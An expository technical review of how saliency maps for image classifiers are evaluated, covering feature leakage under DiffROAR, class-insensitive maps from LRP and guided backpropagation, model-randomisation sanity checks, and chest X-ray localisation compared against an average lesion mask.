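They ran the test for $k$ from 5% to 100%, five times each, on four datasets: SVHN (house numbers), Fashion MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-10 (80,000 ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes).

| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
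| SVHN | MLP | positive at every $k$ below 100% | positive, and about 10 to 30 points higher at $k$ = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST | MLP | no better than random for most $k$ | positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | negative for $k$ below about 40% | positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | negative for $k$ below about 40% | positive |

The scores also rose as the adversarial training guarded against larger changes. With 20% of the pixels left, three other convolutional architectures scored poorly under standard training: DenseNet121 about −5 points, InceptionV3 about 2 and VGG11 about 1. Adversarial training raised all three to about 15.

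Feature leakage doesn't obviously explain the negative scores. If a gradient marks the object's position in this image along with its positions in other images, the top pixels should contain some evidence and some irrelevant background, which would bring the score down towards zero. A negative score requires the gradient to rank useful pixels below useless ones. Shah and colleagues present leakage as a potential explanation of the results on real images, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

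### What retraining measures

The most common complaint about ROAR is that it tests a retrained network instead of the one being explained. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that results from the new network may not hold for the original, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as indicating the key features in the dataset more than measuring a particular model. This is a serious problem for an audit. Suppose a network relies on a hospital's metal letter in an X-ray and its map correctly marks the letter. If the bone alone is enough to predict the label, a network retrained without the letter will do just as well, and the correct map will look worthless.

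Shah and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They argue that networks of the same architecture tend to learn similar features, and cite experiments in support. But they also say that relying on this assumption keeps DiffROAR from being conclusive, which is why they built BlockMNIST. They concede that no such test can work if every pixel alone determines the label, since all rankings are then equally good. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out that Hooker and colleagues had noted this redundancy problem themselves, though they didn't encounter a case of it.

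The shape of the removed region alone can also leak enough class information to distort the score, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) demonstrates. If a map traces the outline of a bird, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. Shah and colleagues argue that the removal method makes no difference because it is the same for every image, and their CIFAR-10 results stayed the same when they filled the holes with random noise instead of black. This is somewhat reassuring, but the subtraction in DiffROAR cancels the leak only if the top and bottom regions leak equally. A negative score could arise partly because the shape of the low-ranked region reveals more about the class.

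The same 2022 work introduced ROAD, a successor to ROAR that fills each hole with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), this effectively hides the shape of the hole from the network. DiffROAR is older than ROAD and has no comparable safeguard, so its exact scores deserve less weight than the BlockMNIST experiments.

### Sensitivity or contribution

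One can object that the BlockMNIST maps are correct. If someone began to draw a digit over the null patch, the logit would change, because the network has learned to detect digits there. The bright null block correctly shows that sensitivity, just as the linear classifier's gradient correctly showed its weights.

Shah and colleagues agree that the effect seems natural in hindsight, but they consider it misleading in a feature attribution. People use these maps to find the regions that mattered most in a particular image, and someone who sees digit-like marks over the null patch will probably conclude that the patch mattered. Shah and colleagues seem right to object to the map's use as an attribution, since people usually misread it even though the calculation is correct.

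The defence doesn't cover integrated gradients and occlusion, which leaked too, because they are meant to measure contributions. The defence also implies that a better gradient calculation wouldn't stop the leakage on BlockMNIST. In the ten-number example, the summing classifier is equally sensitive to all five positions, so any accurate gradient map of it must show five equal marks.

### Adversarial training since 2021

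More recent work supports the finding that adversarial training changes gradient maps, but gives less reason to think that the new maps are more accurate. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared standard and adversarially trained convolutional networks on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. They used ROAD to measure how quickly accuracy falls as the highest-ranked pixels disappear. Higher scores are better:

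| ROAD score | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, standard training | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients, standard training | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients, adversarial training | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The difference is small or absent for the plain gradient, the method Shah and colleagues tested most thoroughly. The two results don't flatly contradict, because ROAD and DiffROAR measure different things. Shah and colleagues had also found that the advantage of adversarial training depends on the test, since standard MLPs passed as well as adversarially trained ones when they skipped the retraining. The ImageNette networks of 2026 are also a weak comparison, because their adversarial training guarded only against very small changes.

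The maps became sparser, with fewer pixels holding most of the total score, and they changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the image. But they changed more relative to the change in the network's output, so two images with nearly the same logits could get noticeably different maps. The 65 graduate students who rated maps from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 trusted the network's classification more when the maps came from adversarially trained networks, at 3.08 on a five-point scale against 2.02. The gradient's ROAD score changed by −0.01 on Fashion MNIST and +0.03 on CIFAR-10.

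In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, a close relative of adversarial training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average of $\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$ plus a measure of the network's complexity. This norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and penalising it tends to push many entries to exactly zero. The result holds in a limit where the data and the hidden units become infinitely many while the attacks shrink to zero size. Gradients of adversarially trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were also sparser, as the theory suggests.

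This fits the ten-number example, where the penalty is smaller for marking one position than for marking five, although those data don't meet the theorem's assumptions. It explains less about BlockMNIST. The penalty takes this form when the attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. Lunk and colleagues found no increase in sparseness when the limit applied instead to the overall (Euclidean) size of the change. Most of the adversarially trained BlockMNIST networks, including the original pair for 0 and 1, were trained with the Euclidean limit, yet their gradients left the null block dark. A sparse map can also mark the wrong pixels, or the same pixels for every image.

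None of these experiments on adversarial training used transformers, so it is an open question whether standard vision transformers leak the way the ResNet18 did. Bhusal and colleagues name transformers and vision-language models as a next step.

Adversarial training also can't repair the map of an existing model, because it produces a different network that uses different evidence. An auditor who has to explain the original network therefore learns little from a clean map of the new one. The new network is usually less accurate on ordinary images, too. On ImageNette, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%.

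## A cat and a dog in one photograph: the same map for both classes

The gradient maps on BlockMNIST correctly described the network's sensitivity. Some popular attribution methods don't do even that, because their maps hardly change when the user asks about a different class. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) used a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain two outputs of VGG-16 for one photograph, the logits of "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They rescaled both maps to values between 0 and 1 and added up the absolute differences over the image. The total was 0.000371, although a single pixel could have contributed as much as 1.

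This is an almost pure case of collapse across targets. The arithmetic of the backward pass causes it, so it has little to do with what VGG-16 learned about cats and dogs. Researchers had already used the same version of LRP to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

### Shares that are never negative

Suppose three inputs contribute 6, 2 and −4 to a unit's sum, for a total of 4. LRP's basic rule divides the unit's share of the logit among them in proportion to these contributions, so they get 1.5, 0.5 and −1 times that share. In networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small window), this rule gives the same map as gradient times input.

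Those maps look noisy. A popular variant multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 ignores the −4, so the inputs get 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Sixt and colleagues call this the z⁺ rule. Deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, two related methods, also use it.

The shares at layer $l$ form a matrix $Z_l$, with one column for each unit in the layer above. The map for class $k$ is then

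$$r = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n v_k$$

where $v_k$ contains the logit of class $k$ and zeros for all other classes. The class affects the map only through this last vector. Under the z⁺ rule, no matrix in the chain has a negative entry.

For a small example, take two classes, two units per layer and the same matrix at every layer:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If both logits are 1, the maps develop like this:

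| Number of layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

Each new layer replaces the two maps with weighted averages of them, and the averages are closer together than the maps were. Here the difference shrinks to a fifth of its previous size with each layer.

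One minus sign prevents this. With the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

the maps after one layer are (0.6, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.6), which are orthogonal. They stay orthogonal however many layers follow, because this matrix turns both maps by the same angle and shrinks them by the same factor.

### Theorem 1 and the shrinking cone

Theorem 1 of *When Explanations Lie* generalises the example. Let $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ be non-negative matrices that approach a limit, and suppose that the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Then their product converges to a matrix of rank 1, which means that all its columns point in the same direction:

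$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots = c\,\gamma^T$$

The columns of $A_1$ are arrows with no negative coordinates, and together they span a cone. Every column of $A_1A_2$ is a sum of those arrows with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. The columns of $A_1A_2$ span a narrower cone, which contains the columns of $A_1A_2A_3$, and the cones keep narrowing toward a single direction, $c$. The proof shows that the cosine of the widest angle between any two columns never decreases, and that it converges to 1 outside the excluded cases.

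Multiplying $c\,\gamma^T$ by any vector $v$ gives $(\gamma^T v)\,c$, a number times $c$. The layers nearest the output, which decide whether the network outputs "cat" or "dog", come last in the product, so once the chain has converged they can change only that number. Software normally rescales a map before drawing it, so the drawn maps for the two classes differ at most in sign.

The stated conditions aren't quite sufficient. The matrix with columns (1, 0) and (1, 2) meets them, but when we multiply it by itself repeatedly, the angle between its columns approaches 45 degrees instead of zero. The last lines of the proof rule this case out by also excluding columns with a single nonzero entry. The gap doesn't affect the z⁺ rule, because each column there adds up to 1. Every new column is then a weighted average of the old ones, and averages that overlap must move closer together.

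A theorem about infinite products might be of little use for a network with 16 layers of weights, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product were identical up to rounding error. In the two-unit example, the difference after 16 layers would be about 7 × 10⁻¹², far too small to represent next to 0.5 in the usual single-precision format.

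Convolutional layers converge more slowly. A filter that covers only one position doesn't mix it with its neighbours, so the columns for different positions are orthogonal and the maps converge separately at each position. Overlapping filters mix neighbouring positions, and in the last stage of ResNet-50, where the grid is only 7 by 7, a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to connect most of it.

### Random logits and random vectors

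Sixt and colleagues checked the theory on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images. In their random-logit test, they computed one saliency map for an image's correct class and another for a randomly chosen class, then compared the two maps by SSIM, where 1 means identical. Methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

A second measure, cosine similarity convergence, shows where in the network the information disappears. It replaces the class vector with two random vectors, sends both down through the backward pass, and records the cosine between them at each layer. If the cosine reaches 1 at some layer, nothing above that layer can change the direction of the map. The paper used five random vectors for each image and reported the median.

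| Method | Treatment of negative values in the backward pass | Alignment of the random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | ignores them | at least 0.99, among the fastest |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | gives them half the weight of positive ones | at least 0.99 |
| LRP, α = 5, β = 4 | gives them nearly equal weight | weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| PatternNet | replaces the weights with patterns estimated from data | at least 0.99, among the fastest |
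| PatternAttribution | multiplies the weights by those patterns | at least 0.99, but slower |
| Guided backpropagation, Deconvnet | removes them at each ReLU | at least 0.99 |
| LRP, basic rule | keeps them | none |
| DeepLIFT | keeps them and mixes them with positive ones | none |

PatternAttribution had passed the shift test of Kindermans and colleagues, so a method can pass that test and still produce the same map for different classes. The proof doesn't cover PatternAttribution, because the method's matrices contain negative entries. Sixt and colleagues inferred the cause of the identical maps from a single set of patterns for VGG-16.

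DeepLIFT, the only modified method whose maps did not converge, compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference image. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, explain that its designers wanted to handle outputs that have levelled off, where the gradient is zero. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each contribute to the other. For example, negative relevance that passes through a negative weight counts as positive in the layer below. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange without changing anything else, the maps converged about as fast as those of the z⁺ rule. (On ResNet-50, numerical errors spoiled the measurement in the first layers.) This is the best evidence for their explanation, because a single change to a working method made its maps converge.

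LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 kept more information about the class on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier. The clean maps that make these methods attractive seem to come partly from discarding the negative values that distinguish the classes.

### Partial repairs

Other researchers had noticed that the maps were insensitive to class and tried to fix this. One proposal uses the basic rule in the dense layers at the top and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers below. On VGG-16, changing the class then changes the brightness of whole areas, but not the fine detail within them. The proposal has less effect on ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer.

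Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen one. In our example, subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map after three layers leaves (0.008, −0.008), which points to the right unit. But these values are small differences between nearly equal numbers, and rounding error can erase them in a deep network. Sixt and colleagues conclude that neither repair removes the underlying convergence.

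They also suggest two reasons why so few people had noticed. People can easily blame the network for an odd map, since nobody knows what the correct map would be. Images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also usually show one labelled object, so users rarely have a reason to ask for the map of a second class.

### Guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Guided backpropagation needs a different explanation because its weights keep their signs. At each ReLU, the ordinary gradient passes a value back only if the unit was active on the image. Guided backpropagation passes it back only if the unit was active and the value is positive. Deconvnet, an older method, passes back any positive value, whether or not the unit was active.

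Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, drew maps of a tabby cat for several logits of VGG-16. The gradient map changed greatly from one logit to the next, while the maps from Deconvnet and guided backpropagation were much cleaner and stayed almost the same. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the average distance between the maps for two random logits was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods.

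Their explanation starts with a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with random Gaussian weights, followed by ReLUs and an output layer that is also random. Consider a small patch $y$ of the image:

1. A filter $w$ is active on the patch only if $w \cdot y > 0$. All the active filters therefore point roughly towards the patch.
2. The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by the weight $V$ that connects it to the chosen class.
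3. In the gradient, $V$ is negative as often as it is positive. The filters cancel on average, and only noise remains.
4. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive values of $V$. It therefore adds up filters that all point roughly towards the patch, and their sideways components cancel.

If the weights have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average contribution of one filter is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

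which is the patch itself, apart from its scale. The class doesn't appear in this formula. Each class selects its own random half of the active filters, but with enough filters every half has the same average. Putting the patches back together approximately recovers the photograph.

Smaller patches require fewer filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that, for patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, at most about a thousand filters are needed to keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters reproduced the tabby better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, even though the fully connected network was given a smaller version of the image.

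Deconvnet produces only noise in this simple network because it doesn't account for which filters were active. If max-pooling is added, Deconvnet selects nearly the same filters as guided backpropagation, because each pooling window passes on its largest value, which usually comes from an active unit.

The argument is weaker for trained networks because their weights are not random. Trained convolutional layers respond to edges and other patterns and filter out patches without them, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the photograph. Nie and colleagues explain why that part doesn't depend on the class by pointing out that two units in VGG-16's first dense layer have almost the same histogram of weights. But two units with the same histogram can apply those weights to entirely different inputs.

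Their experiments are more convincing. They kept the trained convolutional layers and gave the dense layers random weights, and guided backpropagation produced almost the same map as before. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation and Deconvnet maps hardly changed.

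### Alignment with the image

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose replacing the two theories for these similar maps with a single one that doesn't need non-negative matrices. They observe that guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule both delete terms from the backward pass, and that each deletion brings the result closer to the activations of the layer it reaches. They call this closeness alignment and measure it by the cosine between the result and the activations.

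Their first theorem extends the result of Nie and colleagues to any random weights that favour no direction. The second theorem shows that if the values arriving at a layer already resemble its activations, the values leaving it will resemble its input more than if random values had arrived. Alignment can therefore build up from layer to layer until the map resembles the photograph. The second theorem assumes that the weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long, which is nearly true of a random VGG-16 and less true of a trained one. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the gradient's rule with the modified rules one layer at a time, starting at the top, the maps resembled the image more with each replacement, especially in the random network.

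They present another experiment as evidence against convergence to rank 1. They set most of the weights in the top layers to zero instead of randomising them, keeping 0.25% of the inputs to a linear layer and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content, which shouldn't have happened if the top layers had no influence at all.

This counts against complete convergence, but Sixt and colleagues didn't claim complete convergence for convolutional layers. They said the upper layers can still brighten or darken whole areas, and removing nearly all connections to most areas would darken them. The two theories seem compatible. The rank-1 theorem gives a stronger result for the z⁺ rule, since it shows that the chain loses the class whatever the trained weights are, as long as its conditions hold. The alignment account covers more methods and explains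 why the surviving direction looks like the photograph.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps display the information the network used for its decision, rather than scoring the importance of pixels. That reading is generous, because if the maps for "cat" and "dog" are the same, they can't show which information the network used for "cat".

### Random weights and random labels

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when the lowest layers had random weights. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the maps identical for the early layers. The corrected, narrower finding is that guided backpropagation maps depend on the early layers and are nearly unaffected by the later ones. This agrees with the experiment in which Nie and colleagues randomised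 only the dense layers.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of normally trained networks. Their guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so they would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled. Integrated gradients and gradient times input also still showed the shape of the digit, although many of the scores had changed sign.

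New methods can still fail in the same way. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) split a trained ReLU network into two networks with non-negative weights, whose outputs differ by exactly the original output, and ran LRP on the pair. They then randomised the last three layers of VGG-16. The rank correlation between the maps before and after was about 1.00, and their edge-direction similarity was about 0.99, but SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. A change of scale can lower SSIM without affecting the other two measures, and under Theorem 1 the last layers affect only the map's scale. Zimmermann and Loho also attribute the failure to the non-negative weights. Two of their other methods subtract an offset during the backward pass to keep the values from exploding, and the maps from these methods changed strongly when the weights were randomised.

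### Does the outcome depend on the task?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that a method can fail these tests because of the images rather than a flaw in the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of the trained network should mark the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too. The two maps could then agree even if the method describes both networks accurately. Most ImageNet photographs have one centred object and may have the same problem. The choice of task affects both the trained network and the test images, so a fair test has to take the task into account.

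They built tasks in which the trained network should look at something a random one wouldn't single out:

- One network had to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing. For whole digits, the guided backpropagation maps of the trained and random networks clearly differed.
- Two networks saw digits with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added. One had to name the digit and the other the addition. Both were 99% accurate, and guided backpropagation marked the relevant object for each.
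- A ResNet18 saw pairs of small photographs in random order. One came from five classes that determined the label, such as "espresso", and the other from five irrelevant classes, such as "baboon". In the examples shown, guided backpropagation marked only the espresso after training on this task, but both pictures before it.

Yona and Greenfeld are right that similar maps on one task don't prove that a method is independent of the model, and that a clear difference on another task proves it isn't. They conclude that the check gives no reason to prefer the gradient over guided backpropagation, since both pass their version. But their evidence is a handful of example maps. Training on a new task also changes the convolutional layers, which everyone agrees guided backpropagation responds to.

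Their experiments also don't test the cat-and-dog case, because each pair contains only one picture from a class that the network can predict. If the convolutional layers have learned to ignore baboons, a map that is the same for all five classes will still mark the espresso correctly. To detect whether the map stays the same when the target class changes, they would have had to compute one for "banana" with the same network and the same pair.

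The random-logit test changes only the class being explained. The image, the network and the task stay the same, so none of them can account for the result. However, nobody knows how much the two correct maps should differ, especially if they are drawn without showing which values are positive or negative. The algebra is therefore important, because it shows that once the z⁺ chain has converged, the maps agree whatever the evidence for the two classes is, so their agreement can't be informative. For guided backpropagation there is no equally strict result for trained networks, so the evidence is experimental.

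Another objection, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to Binder and colleagues, is that the largest activations still dominate after the top layers are randomised, so maps from methods that follow those activations should change little. To test this, Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest 10% of those above zero. In the higher layers, both choices gave almost the same final map, which suggests that the size of the activations isn't the main cause of the similar maps.

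### Edges differ even when the explanation doesn't

Adebayo and colleagues used a tiny network to show why saliency maps can look so much like edge drawings. The network slides one 3-by-3-pixel filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel are active. In a uniform area such as a clear sky, the same positions are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient. The gradient map therefore shows outlines even if the network is untrained. People easily mistake these outlines for the reasons behind a classification, because they expect the evidence for "bird" to be at the bird's outline.

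Comparing the maps of different photographs would therefore not have revealed the fault in any of these methods, which appears only when the photograph stays the same and the class changes. The matrices of the z⁺ rule contain the image's own activations, so the direction $c$ is different for a cat and a fire engine. Guided backpropagation partly redraws the input photograph. Like an edge drawing, both satisfy separability, and they would also pass a stricter check that required clearly different maps for clearly different pictures.

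Deletion tests and localisation scores can miss it as well. Zimmermann and Loho compared methods on 566 photographs with VGG-16:

| | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion test, up to 20% of pixels | 2.30 | 1.85 | 1.59 |
| Pointing game | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

Higher is better in both rows. Guided backpropagation did well in both, even though it hardly distinguishes between classes. It did have an advantage, because its best layer was chosen on a separate set of images, while integrated gradients had no such choice. Zheng and colleagues explain the deletion result by saying that the highest-scoring pixels feed many active units, so removing them disrupts the network's decision. Removing the outlines of both animals would probably lower the logit for "Persian cat", which would improve the map's score even if it lowered the logit for "King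 Charles spaniel" just as much.

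## Chest X-rays: individual maps against one average mask

Guided backpropagation got a high localisation score although its maps barely depended on the class. On chest X-rays, a map can get a respectable score without using the model or the scan, because disease tends to appear in the same places. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared eight attribution methods with a single mask, which was the average of all the regions that experts had marked in other patients and was used unchanged for every scan. Only one method scored significantly higher than this average mask. A journal version, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021.

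### One picture for every patient

The main task was to find a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, it can appear as just a thin dark strip along the edge of the lung. Arun and colleagues used 10,675 scans from a public dataset in which experts had outlined every pneumothorax. They kept 1,068 scans for testing, of which 246 showed a pneumothorax.

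They trained two convolutional networks, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, to detect whether a scan showed a pneumothorax, without giving them the outlines. InceptionV3 had an AUROC of 0.889 and DenseNet121 had an AUROC of 0.909. AUROC is the probability that a network ranks a random scan with a pneumothorax above a random scan without one.

The eight methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, smoothed integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM (which combines the previous two) and XRAI. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but scores whole image regions and merges them, so its maps consist of solid patches.

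To score a map, Arun and colleagues treated each pixel's value as a prediction of whether that pixel lay inside the expert's outline. At any cut-off, precision is the share of the pixels above it that are inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline's pixels that are above it. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision over all levels of recall. A perfect map scores 1. Random noise scores roughly the fraction of the image that the outline covers, so scores for small lesions start from a low baseline.

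The study repeated the test on 14,863 scans for pneumonia, where experts had drawn boxes instead of outlines. As an upper reference, it used networks that had learned from the experts' regions: a U-Net for the outlines and a RetinaNet for the boxes. These are the results for InceptionV3, with the standard deviation between scans:

| AUPRC | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on experts' regions | 0.404 ± 0.195 | 0.596 ± 0.260 |
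| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 ± 0.240 | 0.519 ± 0.220 |
| Average mask | 0.142 ± 0.149 | 0.465 ± 0.268 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients (worst method) | 0.024 ± 0.021 | 0.160 ± 0.128 |

On pneumothorax, XRAI was significantly better than the average mask. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the mask, and the other four methods were significantly worse. On pneumonia, the mask scored higher than every method except XRAI, which was again significantly better. All eight methods scored below the specially trained network on both tasks.

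The scores vary widely from scan to scan. XRAI's standard deviation on pneumothorax is larger than its mean, and since no score can be negative, many of its maps must have missed the lesion almost completely. With 246 scans, the means are still accurate to within a few hundredths, so the gap of 0.08 between XRAI and the mask is statistically clear. But it is little help in predicting which would do better on the next patient.

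XRAI's lead also depends on the measure. With pixel-level AUROC instead of AUPRC, XRAI scores 0.890 on pneumonia and the average mask scores 0.886. Arun and colleagues preferred AUPRC because most pixels lie outside the lesion, and leaving those pixels dark raises a map's AUROC a lot.

The average mask has an unfair advantage in one respect, because it draws on the regions experts marked in more than two thousand patients, while the classifiers learned only from yes-or-no labels. A method can therefore score lower than the mask and still have found something on its own. But some of the overlap with the expert regions clearly did not come from learning. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients scored significantly higher when the network had random weights than when it was trained.

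### Where lesions usually are

To see how a fixed picture can do so well, suppose we divide the lungs into six zones and every lesion fills exactly one. The fixed picture ranks the zones by how often earlier patients had a lesion there. If a patient has only one correct zone, the score is 1 divided by that zone's rank.

| Zone | Share of patients with the lesion there | Score for those patients |
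|---|---|---|
| Upper right | 40% | 1 |
| Upper left | 30% | 0.5 |
| Middle right | 15% | 0.33 |
| Middle left | 10% | 0.25 |
| Lower right | 5% | 0.2 |
| Lower left | 0% | – |

If new patients follow the same proportions, the picture will score 0.635 on average, compared with 0.41 for a random ranking of the zones. It is exactly right for 40% of patients and nearly useless for the 5% with a lesion at the lower right. We should therefore expect a fixed picture's scores to vary widely between scans.

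Real lesions aren't spread evenly either. In an upright patient, leaked air rises and tends to collect at the top of the lung. An enlarged heart is an extreme case, because the heart is in nearly the same place in everyone. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, found that a fixed box located it with a perfect score of 1.0. Some developers use this regularity on purpose. *ThoraX-PriorNet* (2022) describes a classifier guided by maps of where each disease typically occurs.

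The pneumonia scores are higher than the pneumothorax scores partly because pneumonia is marked with boxes and pneumothorax with outlines. A box around a lesion includes all the pixels inside its outline and some extra ones, so any map, even random noise, overlaps it more easily. We can't conclude from the table that the maps explained the pneumonia classifier better.

### The same score does not mean the same map

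A method whose score matches the average mask's may still produce different maps for different patients. In the six-zone example, a method that ranks the correct zone first in 45% of patients and third in the rest would score 0.633, almost the same as the fixed picture, even if it never produced the same map twice. The control shows that a localisation score can come from typical positions alone, but not that any particular method's score did.

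To find out whether maps collapse across patients, we have to compare the maps with each other. Arun and colleagues did this only in passing. They needed a threshold for a randomisation check like that of Adebayo and colleagues, so they calculated the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from different test scans. They also trained a second InceptionV3 and compared the two networks' maps of the same scan, which they call a test of repeatability. They didn't set the two results side by side, but the comparison is revealing:

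| Mean SSIM | Two patients, one network | One patient, two networks |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.631 | 0.643 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.646 | 0.836 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | 0.314 | 0.176 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.315 | 0.270 |

On pneumothorax, XRAI's maps of two different patients were about as similar as its maps of one patient from two networks. SmoothGrad's maps depended more on the network than on the patient. Across all eight methods and both tasks, the highest average similarity between maps of different patients was 0.646, which is not close to 1, so by this measure none of the methods produced nearly identical maps for different patients. The comparison is rough because it uses 50 pairs and because chest X-rays resemble each other, so part of the similarity between maps may be correct.

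### Repeatability and reproducibility

Arun and colleagues also tested reproducibility by comparing InceptionV3's maps with DenseNet121's. In both tests they required an average SSIM above 0.5, halfway between no structural similarity (0) and identical maps (1).

On pneumothorax, only XRAI and guided Grad-CAM passed the repeatability test. No method passed the reproducibility test, though XRAI came closest at 0.487. On pneumonia, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM and XRAI passed both tests, and guided backpropagation passed only the repeatability test. Two separately trained U-Nets reached 0.976 on pneumothorax. A high score is probably easier for U-Nets to reach because most of their output is black, and two mostly black images agree almost everywhere.

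These tests measure something users care about. If a hospital retrains its classifier and the accuracy stays the same, doctors will be puzzled when the maps change. But the retrained classifier may have learned to use different evidence, in which case the maps should change. Arun and colleagues accept that two models don't have to share the same explanation, but call robustness to such retraining an ideal trait.

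High repeatability isn't good evidence for a method. The average mask would score a perfect 1 for both repeatability and reproducibility, because it ignores the network. XRAI had the best scores on both, but its maps didn't change enough when the network's weights were randomised. Arun and colleagues suggest that XRAI's maps are stable because it merges small regions into larger ones. This merging may also hide real differences between networks.

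The ranking depends on the measure here too. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), an earlier short paper by the same group, used Spearman's rank correlation on the pneumonia scans and found that Grad-CAM, not XRAI, produced the most similar maps across the two architectures.

### A chest tube outside the outline

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by draining the air through a chest tube, so a classifier can learn that a tube usually means a pneumothorax. Much of the tube may lie outside the expert's outline, and a map that correctly marked the tube would then overlap poorly with that outline. Poor overlap therefore doesn't prove that a map is wrong about what the model used.

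Arun and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They add that signs of a hospital stay, such as low lung volumes or the look of a portable X-ray, may help a classifier predict pneumonia. These signs affect the whole image, so nobody could draw a useful outline around them.

A larger benchmark, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), had the same problem. It compared seven methods with radiologists who had marked the same scans. All seven located disease less well than the radiologists overall, and the gap for Grad-CAM was largest when lesions were small or had complex shapes. But a low localisation score does not show whether the model used the wrong part of the scan, the map misrepresented what the model used, or both.

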